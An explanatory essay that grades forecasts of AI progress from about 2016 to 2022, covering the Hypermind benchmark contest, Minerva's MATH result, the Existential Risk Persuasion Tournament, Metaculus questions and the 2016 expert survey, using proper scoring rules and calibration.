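# How well forecasts from 2020 about the pace of AI held up, and why near-term change was underestimated

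## What does it mean for a forecast about AI to hold up?

AI forecasting, the attempt to predict how quickly artificial intelligence will improve and how it will affect the economy and society, is decades old. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted twelve major surveys of experts and non-experts since 2006 alone, and judged that most earlier attempts had not been very effective. They made an exception for a chart in the 1995 first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the trend, and concluded that a program would overtake the human champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him.

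Between 2020 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, forecasters gave numbers and dates for AI test scores, human-level AI, spending, jobs and adoption. Many of those forecasts can now be graded. People often conclude that the forecasters expected too little change and expected it too late, and often attribute this to exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor. Testing either claim requires a standard for whether a forecast held up, one that considers both how close it came and how much error the forecaster allowed for. A forecaster who predicts a score of 50% and sees 57% has done well if she claimed to know the answer to within ten points, but badly if she claimed to know it to within two.

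### AI in 2020

The most discussed AI system of 2020 was GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave its size as 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Given between ten and a hundred worked examples of a task, GPT-3 could often do new ones correctly with no further training. Under those conditions it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. It scored 65.2% on analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, where the average applicant scored 57%. Readers could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. On some tests, but not all, it beat programs trained specifically for that test (*The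 AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). It also failed at some simple tasks. Its accuracy on five-digit sums was 9–10%, it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. In a test reported in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), it continued a story about a thirsty person who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it by saying that the person was now dead.

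Researchers in 2020 disagreed about whether a larger model would fix such failures. In January of that year, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. If data and computing power do not run short, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling cuts the loss by about 5% and a hundredfold increase cuts it by about 30%. They had not yet seen any departure from the curve, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen took GPT-3 as grounds for building far larger models. Marcus and Davis thought that a hundred times more data had helped only a bit, and Brown and colleagues themselves expected that scaling up text prediction alone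 would probably hit limits. Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how to convert loss into abilities. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only half the time and managed less than 10% on every other arithmetic task, so its scores gave little hint of what the full model would do. When researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met in October 2020, one of them compared the steadiness of the gains to a law of physics, yet the summary by Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, still listed the limits of scaling as an open question. The question was still open in mid-2022, when Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers on language software for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* A large majority rejected the idea that scaling up existing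 techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field, though a researcher could reject such a strong claim and still expect rapid progress.

### What forecasters were predicting

A forecast of a score or quantity on a set date is the easiest to grade, because someone can look up the figure when the date arrives. A 2021 contest asked for forecasts of this kind, on the best scores on several AI tests at fixed dates. The wording of the question still matters. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia test TriviaQA when the testers gave it no worked examples and 71.2% when they gave it several, so a forecast of "the TriviaQA score" could be graded against either of two figures about seven points apart.

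Some forecasts estimate when a particular event will happen. Most often that event has been human-level AI, which roughly means systems that match people across most mental work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues pointed out that no metric existed for progress towards such a target. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Until the event happens, a grader can do little more than check how much probability the forecaster gave to the years that have already passed.

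Other forecasts concern the spread of AI through the economy, such as how many firms use it, how much they spend, and which jobs disappear. In a well-known early example, the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne projected that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. A job can stay susceptible for thirty years without anyone automating it, so employment statistics showing that these jobs survived would not contradict the forecast. Forecasts of this kind also depend on what firms and workers choose to do with a system once it exists, so someone who correctly predicts test scores can still be wrong about adoption.

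### Medians, intervals and scores

A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes. Statisticians write such a forecast as a cumulative distribution function, F, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) does. For any value y, F(y) is the probability that the outcome will be y or lower. The median forecast is the value at which F reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below it. A 90% prediction interval should contain the outcome with 90% probability, and it usually runs from the value where F is 5% to the value where F is 95%. Once the outcome is known, the value of F at that outcome is the outcome percentile. An outcome percentile of 50 means that the outcome fell on the median, and 99 means that the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything higher.

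Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. Because she should sometimes miss, judging her calibration requires a run of forecasts. Even a well-calibrated forecast may give people little useful information, as when someone predicts tomorrow's weather by quoting the long-run average for the date. Statisticians therefore also value sharpness, the narrowness of a forecast, although *Improving probabilistic wind speed forecasting using M-Rice distribution and spatial data integration* (2023) uses it to choose between forecasts only once they are calibrated.

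A proper scoring rule takes account of both qualities in one number. It gives each pair of forecast and outcome a score, S(F, y), and under the usual convention a lower score is better. The rule is proper if honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution G. Then her expected score from stating G must be at least as good as her expected score from stating any other distribution F:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where the outcome Y follows G.

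Weather forecasters were the first to use such rules, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). One of the simplest is the logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the logarithm is base 2, the score is measured in bits.

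In an invented example, Nora and Walter each forecast the best AI score, one year from now, on a test that no system has yet taken. Both have a median of 50%. Nora's 90% interval runs from 40% to 60%, and Walter's from 30% to 70%. The table gives the probability each forecaster assigns to each range of results, and the logarithmic score each receives if the result falls in that range.

| Result | Nora's probability | Nora's score (bits) | Walter's probability | Walter's score (bits) |
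|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | 6.64 | 5% | 4.32 |
| 30–40% | 4% | 4.64 | 15% | 2.74 |
| 40–50% | 45% | 1.15 | 30% | 1.74 |
| 50–60% | 45% | 1.15 | 30% | 1.74 |
| 60–70% | 4% | 4.64 | 15% | 2.74 |
| Above 70% | 1% | 6.64 | 5% | 4.32 |

If the result is 55%, Nora beats Walter by about 0.6 bits because her forecast was more precise. If it is 74%, both medians are wrong by the same 24 points, but Nora loses by 2.3 bits because she gave such a result a 1% chance. That loss cancels her gains from about four results in the middle. So Walter comes out ahead if more than about one result in five is above 70% and the rest fall between 40% and 60%. If Walter stated Nora's probabilities while still believing his own, his expected score would worsen from 2.30 to 2.75 bits.

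The logarithmic score has another advantage when growth is fast. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that it compares two forecasts the same way even if the grader changes the scale of the quantity, for example from dollars to the logarithm of dollars. Under other proper rules, such a change can reverse the ranking of the two forecasts. Two proper rules can also rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, so a narrow lead under one rule is weak evidence of skill.

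### Four limits on any grading

Many forecasts from 2020 have not come due, and those that have are not a fair sample of the rest. If a forecaster's median date for an event was 2040 and the event happened in 2025, the fifteen-year error is already visible, but if the event happens in 2060, nobody will know until then. So among medians set far in the future, the only errors visible in 2026 are dates that were too late. Forecasts with near dates partly offset this, because they can already be shown to be too early, as when an event expected by 2023 has still not happened. The problem was known at the time, and the experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted put the validation of partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities.

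A single event can also decide several questions at once. Brown and colleagues combined GPT-3's results on 42 benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) in one chart, and anyone who had not foreseen that model could have missed on many of them. Several misses with a shared cause are weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent misses. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for four benchmarks and all four results fall outside them. The chance of that is one in ten thousand if the results are independent, but it can be as high as one in ten if one new model moves all four in the same direction.

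A benchmark may be discussed because its scores rose surprisingly fast, and a grader who picks benchmarks after seeing the results will make even a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose Walter issues many forecasts like the one above and all his probabilities are exactly right. The score will end above 60% in a fifth of them. If we grade only those cases, his median will be too low in every one, and the result will fall outside his 90% interval in a quarter of them, rather than the tenth he promised. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examines it for extreme events. The best protection is to grade every question on a list fixed in advance. This removes the grader's choice, though the people who wrote the list may still have favoured tests on which they expected scores to change.

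Finally, a forecast has to be specific enough to score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that a forecasting target commonly has to be well specified and "unambiguously evaluable" to be of value, and much of the argument over scaling did not meet that standard. Branwen asked whether the 2020s would bring "sigmoid or singularity", meaning a levelling-off or an explosion, but gave no measure for telling them apart. On the sceptical side, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) described GPT-3 as just a bigger GPT-2, and later predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. People who disagree about whether today's models are smart will disagree about whether that prediction came true. Branwen came closer to a gradable forecast when he guessed that WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, would "fall"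 by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. He named a test and a model size, but he gave no date and did not say what score would count as falling. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he judged that his essay had held up. He may well have been right about the direction, but he had set no figure in advance that others could use to check his judgement.

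## How well did forecasts of AI test scores hold up?

Most of the evidence on test scores comes from two forecasting projects. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning research group at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants. In both, forecasters underestimated the scores AI systems would reach in mathematics and general knowledge. But the most quoted underestimate, on a mathematics test, depends on a result that Google published the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, that forecast would probably have been too high.

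### The 2021 contest on Hypermind

Steinhardt's group asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH, which the group built, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions and does not offer a choice of answers. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best program scored about 7% when the test came out in early 2021. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with questions from sources such as practice papers for American university entrance. Guessing would score about 25%, GPT-3 scored 44%, and specialists working in their own subjects would score about 90%.

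The other two test vision. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs that a program sorts into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. In the adversarial version, an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels to fool the program, and the score is the share of pictures it still labels correctly. Something Something v2 is a collection of short videos of people handling objects, and the program has to name the action in each, such as pushing something from left to right.

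Each contestant gave a probability distribution for every benchmark and date, and Hypermind combined these into one forecast. Under the rules, which Steinhardt repeated in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), a score counted even if only the developer could use the model, as long as the developer had reported the score in a paper or through an official company channel. On MATH, developers could train a model in any way that did not use the test problems. Prizes totaled $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so they stood to earn an average of about $20 each per forecast.

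These were the forecasts for the first date, with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that date | Result minus forecast | Position in the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | Above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | Above it |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Inside it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Inside it |

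Scores rose faster than forecast on three benchmarks and more slowly on the fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10. Steinhardt found the slower progress worrying because that benchmark was the only one of the four that measures a safety property.

Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four about 5% of the time if the results were independent, and up to 20% of the time if the misses tended to occur together. The size of the misses is therefore more informative than their number. Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH by June 2022. The best model scored 50.3%.

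### Minerva, and the day before

The system that scored 50.3% was Minerva, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Google built it by further training an existing model, PaLM, on technical papers and web pages full of mathematics. Earlier teams had often removed formulas when they collected web text, but Google kept them. Minerva also wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It attempted each problem many times and submitted its most frequent answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers are less likely to match each other than right ones.

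*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* estimates that voting among answers added almost 17 points to Minerva's score, which would have been about 33% without it. It also estimates that the full model did only about 7 points better than a version with 62 billion parameters. That smaller version, about a third the size of GPT-3, would have scored about 43% with voting, more than three times the forecast. The people who released MATH had observed that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. They were largely right, and the better methods arrived about fifteen months after the 6.9% record of March 2021.

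Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the contest's first forecasts came due, apparently by coincidence. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) describes Minerva as raising the record from 7% to 50%, so the best score the day before appears to have been near 7%, where it had stood since March 2021. Graded on 29 June, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high, and a no-change forecast of 6.9% would have been almost exactly right. A day later, the no-change forecast would have been 43 points too low.

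If the records on the other three benchmarks did not also change overnight, then on 29 June forecasters had overestimated progress on two benchmarks (MATH and adversarial CIFAR-10) and underestimated it on two (MMLU and Something Something v2). Someone grading the contest that afternoon would have had no reason to conclude that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. The 2022 MATH result alone is therefore poor evidence that forecasters tend to err in a particular direction.

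The date of Minerva's publication does not explain the whole miss, though. Google already had Minerva on 29 June, so the published record jumped overnight without any sudden change in the mathematical ability of AI systems. If Google had waited until 1 July to publish, the forecast for 2022 would have been slightly too high, but the forecast for 2023 would still have been far too low. In 2021 the contestants predicted a record of 21% for June 2023, and the actual record was 69.6%. They did not expect a score above 50% until 2025, an error of about three years that would have changed little if Minerva had been published a day or a month later.

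The MMLU forecast would have been too low even if the deadline had been months earlier. DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0% on 8 December 2021, little more than two months after the contest stopped taking entries, and that was already above the forecast for June 2022. Its successor, Chinchilla, set the record of 67.5% on 29 March 2022, three months before the deadline. Different models set the MATH and MMLU records, so no single release decided both questions, although both models benefited from the general advance in language models.

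The forecasters' clearest mistake was overconfidence about MATH. A benchmark record stays flat until some team publishes a better result, and then it may rise by a few points or by forty. In 2021 few teams had made a serious attempt on MATH, and the 6.9% record belonged to a version of GPT-2, a model far smaller than the best ones available. A forecaster could reasonably have thought the record would probably barely move in a year, while still allowing a fair chance that a large laboratory would make a serious attempt and score several times higher. Such jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, a test in which a program supplies the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. With this history in mind, one reader of Steinhardt's results argued that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but conceded that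 this was easy to say afterwards.

People also disagreed about whether MATH was as hard as its reputation. A forecaster who had made a public bet on slow AI progress, with a score on MATH among its terms, downloaded the problems after Minerva's result and found that many were routine exercises, some simple enough for ordinary algebra software. If so, the test was easier than people had believed, and Minerva's score was weaker evidence of language models' power than it first seemed. An opponent replied that if existing models had already had the ability, unused, that was a reason to expect faster progress. Both points have merit. An easy test explains why the record could jump so far, but the contestants could have read the same problems in 2021.

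### Were the contestants simply bad at it?

Twenty dollars a forecast does not pay for much research, and Hypermind's software added another problem. On some questions it capped the standard deviation of a contestant's distribution, so people could not enter an interval as wide as they wanted. The cap may explain the miss on MMLU, but it explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, had written in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he had been free to choose its width. On MATH he had not used all the width allowed, and he thought it very likely that the result, 50.3%, would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap.

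Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used software that put no limit on the shape of the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, four years early. Because a record cannot fall, the 2026 result would land at the 75th percentile or higher. Calibrated forecasters see that a quarter of the time, so it did not by itself show a poor forecast, but with four years left the final percentile was likely to be much higher. The Samotsvety forecast is also better evidence of underestimation than the contest's 2022 forecast, because its result did not depend on whether Google published on 29 June or 1 July.

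The contestants were general forecasters, although accounts of the contest often treat their predictions as those of experts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, cites it as a case in which "experts dramatically underestimated progress". No AI researchers are known to have registered comparable predictions in advance, and the evidence about what they expected is mostly Steinhardt's own recollection. He wrote in 2021 that the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 astonished him, and that he was not sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He believed most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did.

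A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective: 2020–2022* urged caution for another reason, citing an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. It had found weak evidence that the site's users expected more progress than occurred. The commenter thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to outweigh that finding.

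### The XPT

The XPT offers a second test, with more people, more time and questions on many subjects besides AI. About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *Results from the Existential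 Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. One participant recalled that only about a third of the group joined in the discussion, and claimed to have been counted as a superforecaster without being one. This is one person's memory of one group, but it is a reason not to treat the two labels as exact.

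By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each side assigned to four AI results. Three are scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

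| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows seem to give the probability that forecasters assigned to a score at least as high as the one achieved. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time. If the results were perfectly correlated, those chances would be about 25% and 10%. The true chances lie somewhere in between. The experts' forecasts were therefore low but not clearly miscalibrated, while the evidence of miscalibration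 is stronger for the superforecasters. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most.

In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed 55%, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* attributes this to their having missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran short of time. The AI experts were more likely to have heard of it, and their final median for 2024 was 80%. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from following the news in their field rather than from understanding where the field was going.

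Knowing unpublished results can give an even larger advantage. A commenter on the same post, who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT, stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Forecasting published records partly means predicting what laboratories have already done but not yet announced, and most forecasters do not have that information.

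### All 38 questions

Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all 38 XPT questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple methods: a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation, which continued each quantity along its recent path. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. When the question is whether a rare disaster will occur within two years, a method that always answers "no" will usually score slightly better than a thoughtful person who says 5%. We can therefore learn little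 from this comparison about how either method would have done on AI scores alone. As the MATH record shows, a no-change forecast can be accurate and then quickly become badly wrong.

The medians of the participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it cannot help when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as happened with the Olympiad.

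The participants made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

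The same people who underestimated progress in language models greatly overestimated progress in carbon capture, which is hard to reconcile with a general human tendency to underestimate technological change. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Some of their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own subject, which happened to be right for AI. The comparison is only suggestive, because the AI and climate experts were presumably mostly different people.

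## Was all progress underestimated, or only test scores?

The Hypermind contest and the XPT produced only a few results on AI, mostly about mathematics and language, where scores rose unusually fast. To find out whether forecasters generally underestimated progress, we need larger sets of questions that cover more than test scores. The most useful set comes from a tournament on Metaculus, the public forecasting site. Overall, its forecasts were neither too high nor too low. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware and the number of research papers.

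### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned the questions in 2019 to cover hardware and supercomputing, benchmarks, research trends, and economic impact. Metaculus offered $50,000 in prizes, according to the tournament's announcement. Contestants predicted quantities such as the computing power a dollar would buy, the number of papers researchers would post in some branch of machine learning, and the market value of certain technology companies.

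*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) graded forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, it used Metaculus's combined forecast when the question closed. This forecast gives more weight to people who have been accurate before.

His test for bias uses outcome percentiles, which measure how much of the forecast distribution lay below the actual result. For example, one question was about COCO, a benchmark in which a program draws boxes around the objects in photographs. Forecasters had to predict the best score on 14 June 2021. Their combined median was 57.36, and they gave a 50% chance to a score between 57.32 and 57.61. The best score was 58.70. About 97% of the forecast distribution lay below that, so the outcome percentile was 97.

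One such result proves little, because a calibrated forecaster will see a percentile of 97 or more about 3% of the time. So Prieto calculated the percentile for every resolved question. On some questions a lower number means faster progress, and he reversed those so that a high percentile always meant more progress than people had expected. If the forecasters were calibrated, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Bunching near 100 means the forecasters underestimated progress, and bunching near 0 means they overestimated it. If the percentiles bunch at both ends, the forecasters were overconfident but not biased in either direction.

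Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap between the share of percentiles below any given value and the share expected from an even spread. With 69 independent questions, that gap must exceed about 16 percentage points to reject an even spread at the 5% level. The observed gap did not, so the pool as a whole gave no evidence of bias.

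Outcome percentiles can be evenly spread even when the forecasts have two biases that cancel out. Suppose the percentiles are 55, 70, 80 and 95 on four benchmark questions, and 5, 20, 30 and 45 on four questions about the number of research papers. The eight numbers are spread fairly evenly and average 50. But the benchmark percentiles average 75 and the others average 25, because the median forecast was too low on every benchmark and too high on every count of papers.

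Prieto found much the same pattern when he split the questions by category. Contestants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing and the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. The difference between benchmarks and the computing and paper questions was statistically significant, but the difference from economic indicators was less certain.

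Prieto's four categories closely match the themes that Open Philanthropy had set for the tournament. This makes his finding less likely to be a product of dividing up the results after seeing them, which can usually turn up some group that looks biased. His finding is also more robust than the 2022 result on MATH, which depended on the day Google chose to publish, because he saw no sign that papers released just before a deadline had caused the biggest misses.

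However, an outcome percentile does not measure the size of a miss. On COCO the median was only 1.3 points too low, an error of about 2%. The percentile was extreme because the forecasters were almost certain the record would not change, and a better paper came out about a month after the question closed. As on MATH, the forecasters may have been overconfident about when the next record would come. Because records only rise, such overconfidence looks like pessimism about AI.

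The overestimates also need careful interpretation. Prieto questioned whether several of the other measures had much to do with AI. One was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and some of which lack the graphics chips AI developers use. Another, the number of papers posted in six months, may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. In a discussion of his post, he attributed the least accurate computing forecasts to a jump in graphics chip prices, which he thought was due to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. He was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker.

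So the tournament gives no reason to think that people overestimated AI research itself. It does show that the same forecasters could be too cautious about test scores and too hopeful about other numbers they associated with AI. If they had a general tendency to underestimate growth, we would expect them to have underestimated the numbers for chips and papers too.

The contestants were not especially accurate either. Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by how much better it did than a flat distribution, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than the flat distribution. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for the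 site. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat, but he had found that, within the tournament, forecasts made further ahead were no less accurate.

### Other questions on the same site

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found weak evidence of the opposite bias. He examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, using the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

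Most of the evidence came from 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time, but Dillon warned that they probably weren't. When he used the crowd's 25th-percentile forecasts instead of the median, the expected number fell to about 13.7 and the chance of 11 or fewer rose to 25%.

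Some developments also failed to happen for reasons largely unrelated to the difficulty of the task. On one question, apparently nobody had tried to improve the score. On another, a team had met the technical target but had not made the journal submission that the question required. Half of the 41 questions ran for 77 days or less, so they mostly tested whether people could predict what researchers would finish and publish within a few months.

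Dillon found that progress was faster than forecast on eight of 16 questions that asked for a number, and slower on the other eight. But the forecasters were overconfident. Only two of the results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see so few about 0.2% of the time.

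Another 41 questions asked when an event would occur. Only seven of the events had occurred, six of them earlier than forecast. Counting only these can exaggerate how often forecasters expected too little, because it leaves out events that were expected but had not yet happened. Dillon therefore looked at every event that forecasters had given at least a 25% chance of happening by then. The stated probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of these 11 events should have happened, but only four had.

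These findings are compatible with Prieto's. Both found no overall bias on numerical questions, and Dillon did not separate benchmarks from other questions. Dillon's sign of excessive optimism came from yes-or-no questions, which Prieto's tournament sample did not include. Prieto also found no bias in forecasts on 34 questions that Metaculus had put to some of its best forecasters and to AI safety experts in late 2019 and early 2020.

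In 2023 Metaculus published its own review of 152 resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical. It scored the yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The site's users scored 0.207. Even perfectly calibrated users would have scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions could easily have gone either way.

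For numerical questions, Metaculus treated each forecast distribution as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for whether the result would be below each possible value, and in effect averaged their Brier scores. Users scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a flat distribution. The forecasts clearly contained useful information, although the site's own staff made the assessment. The staff did not test whether users tended to predict too much or too little progress, so the review cannot settle the disagreement over bias.

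### What AI researchers expected in 2016

All of these questions come from one website. An older survey of AI researchers provides a separate check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, including folding laundry as well as a shop worker can and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone.

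Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, estimated that the researchers' answers implied AI would reach about nine milestones by the time he graded the forecasts, and judged that it had reached ten. In his view, AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. So in this survey too, underestimates and overestimates partly cancelled out.

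Levermore then tested whether different dates would have improved the researchers' Brier score of 0.21. He calculated that the score would have worsened to about 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 50% longer, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone to take only two-thirds as long. Even a shift by a factor of 1.2 in either direction made it worse. His rounding exaggerates some of these differences. Rescoring his published table, with every probability below 10% raised to 10% as he describes, gives about 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, which is still worse than the score for the researchers' own dates.

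One copy of Levermore's post gives the researchers' score as 0.19, but Levermore corrected this to 0.21 two days after publication. He no longer thought that AI had beaten the best players of the strategy game StarCraft, but he now accepted that it could explain its moves in a computer game, so the number of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because he had counted the researchers' forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The whole correction came from the milestone for explaining moves, for which he had counted their forecast as 10%.

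A score this sensitive to one judgement is not strong evidence of skill. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be reached, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. However, Levermore's method puts the researchers at some disadvantage because he rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

Many of the milestones were also vague. Levermore did not think that AI could yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, but the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), counted this as achieved that year. If Levermore had agreed, the researchers' score would have been 0.24, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15.

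The survey's wording also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song typically said in ten years, but when the question was how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%. The two versions should produce matching answers. Levermore scored only the answers given as years, while Grace and colleagues combined both versions and got noticeably different dates. Of the eight milestones Levermore treated as having at least an even chance by his cut-off, six fall after it on the combined dates.

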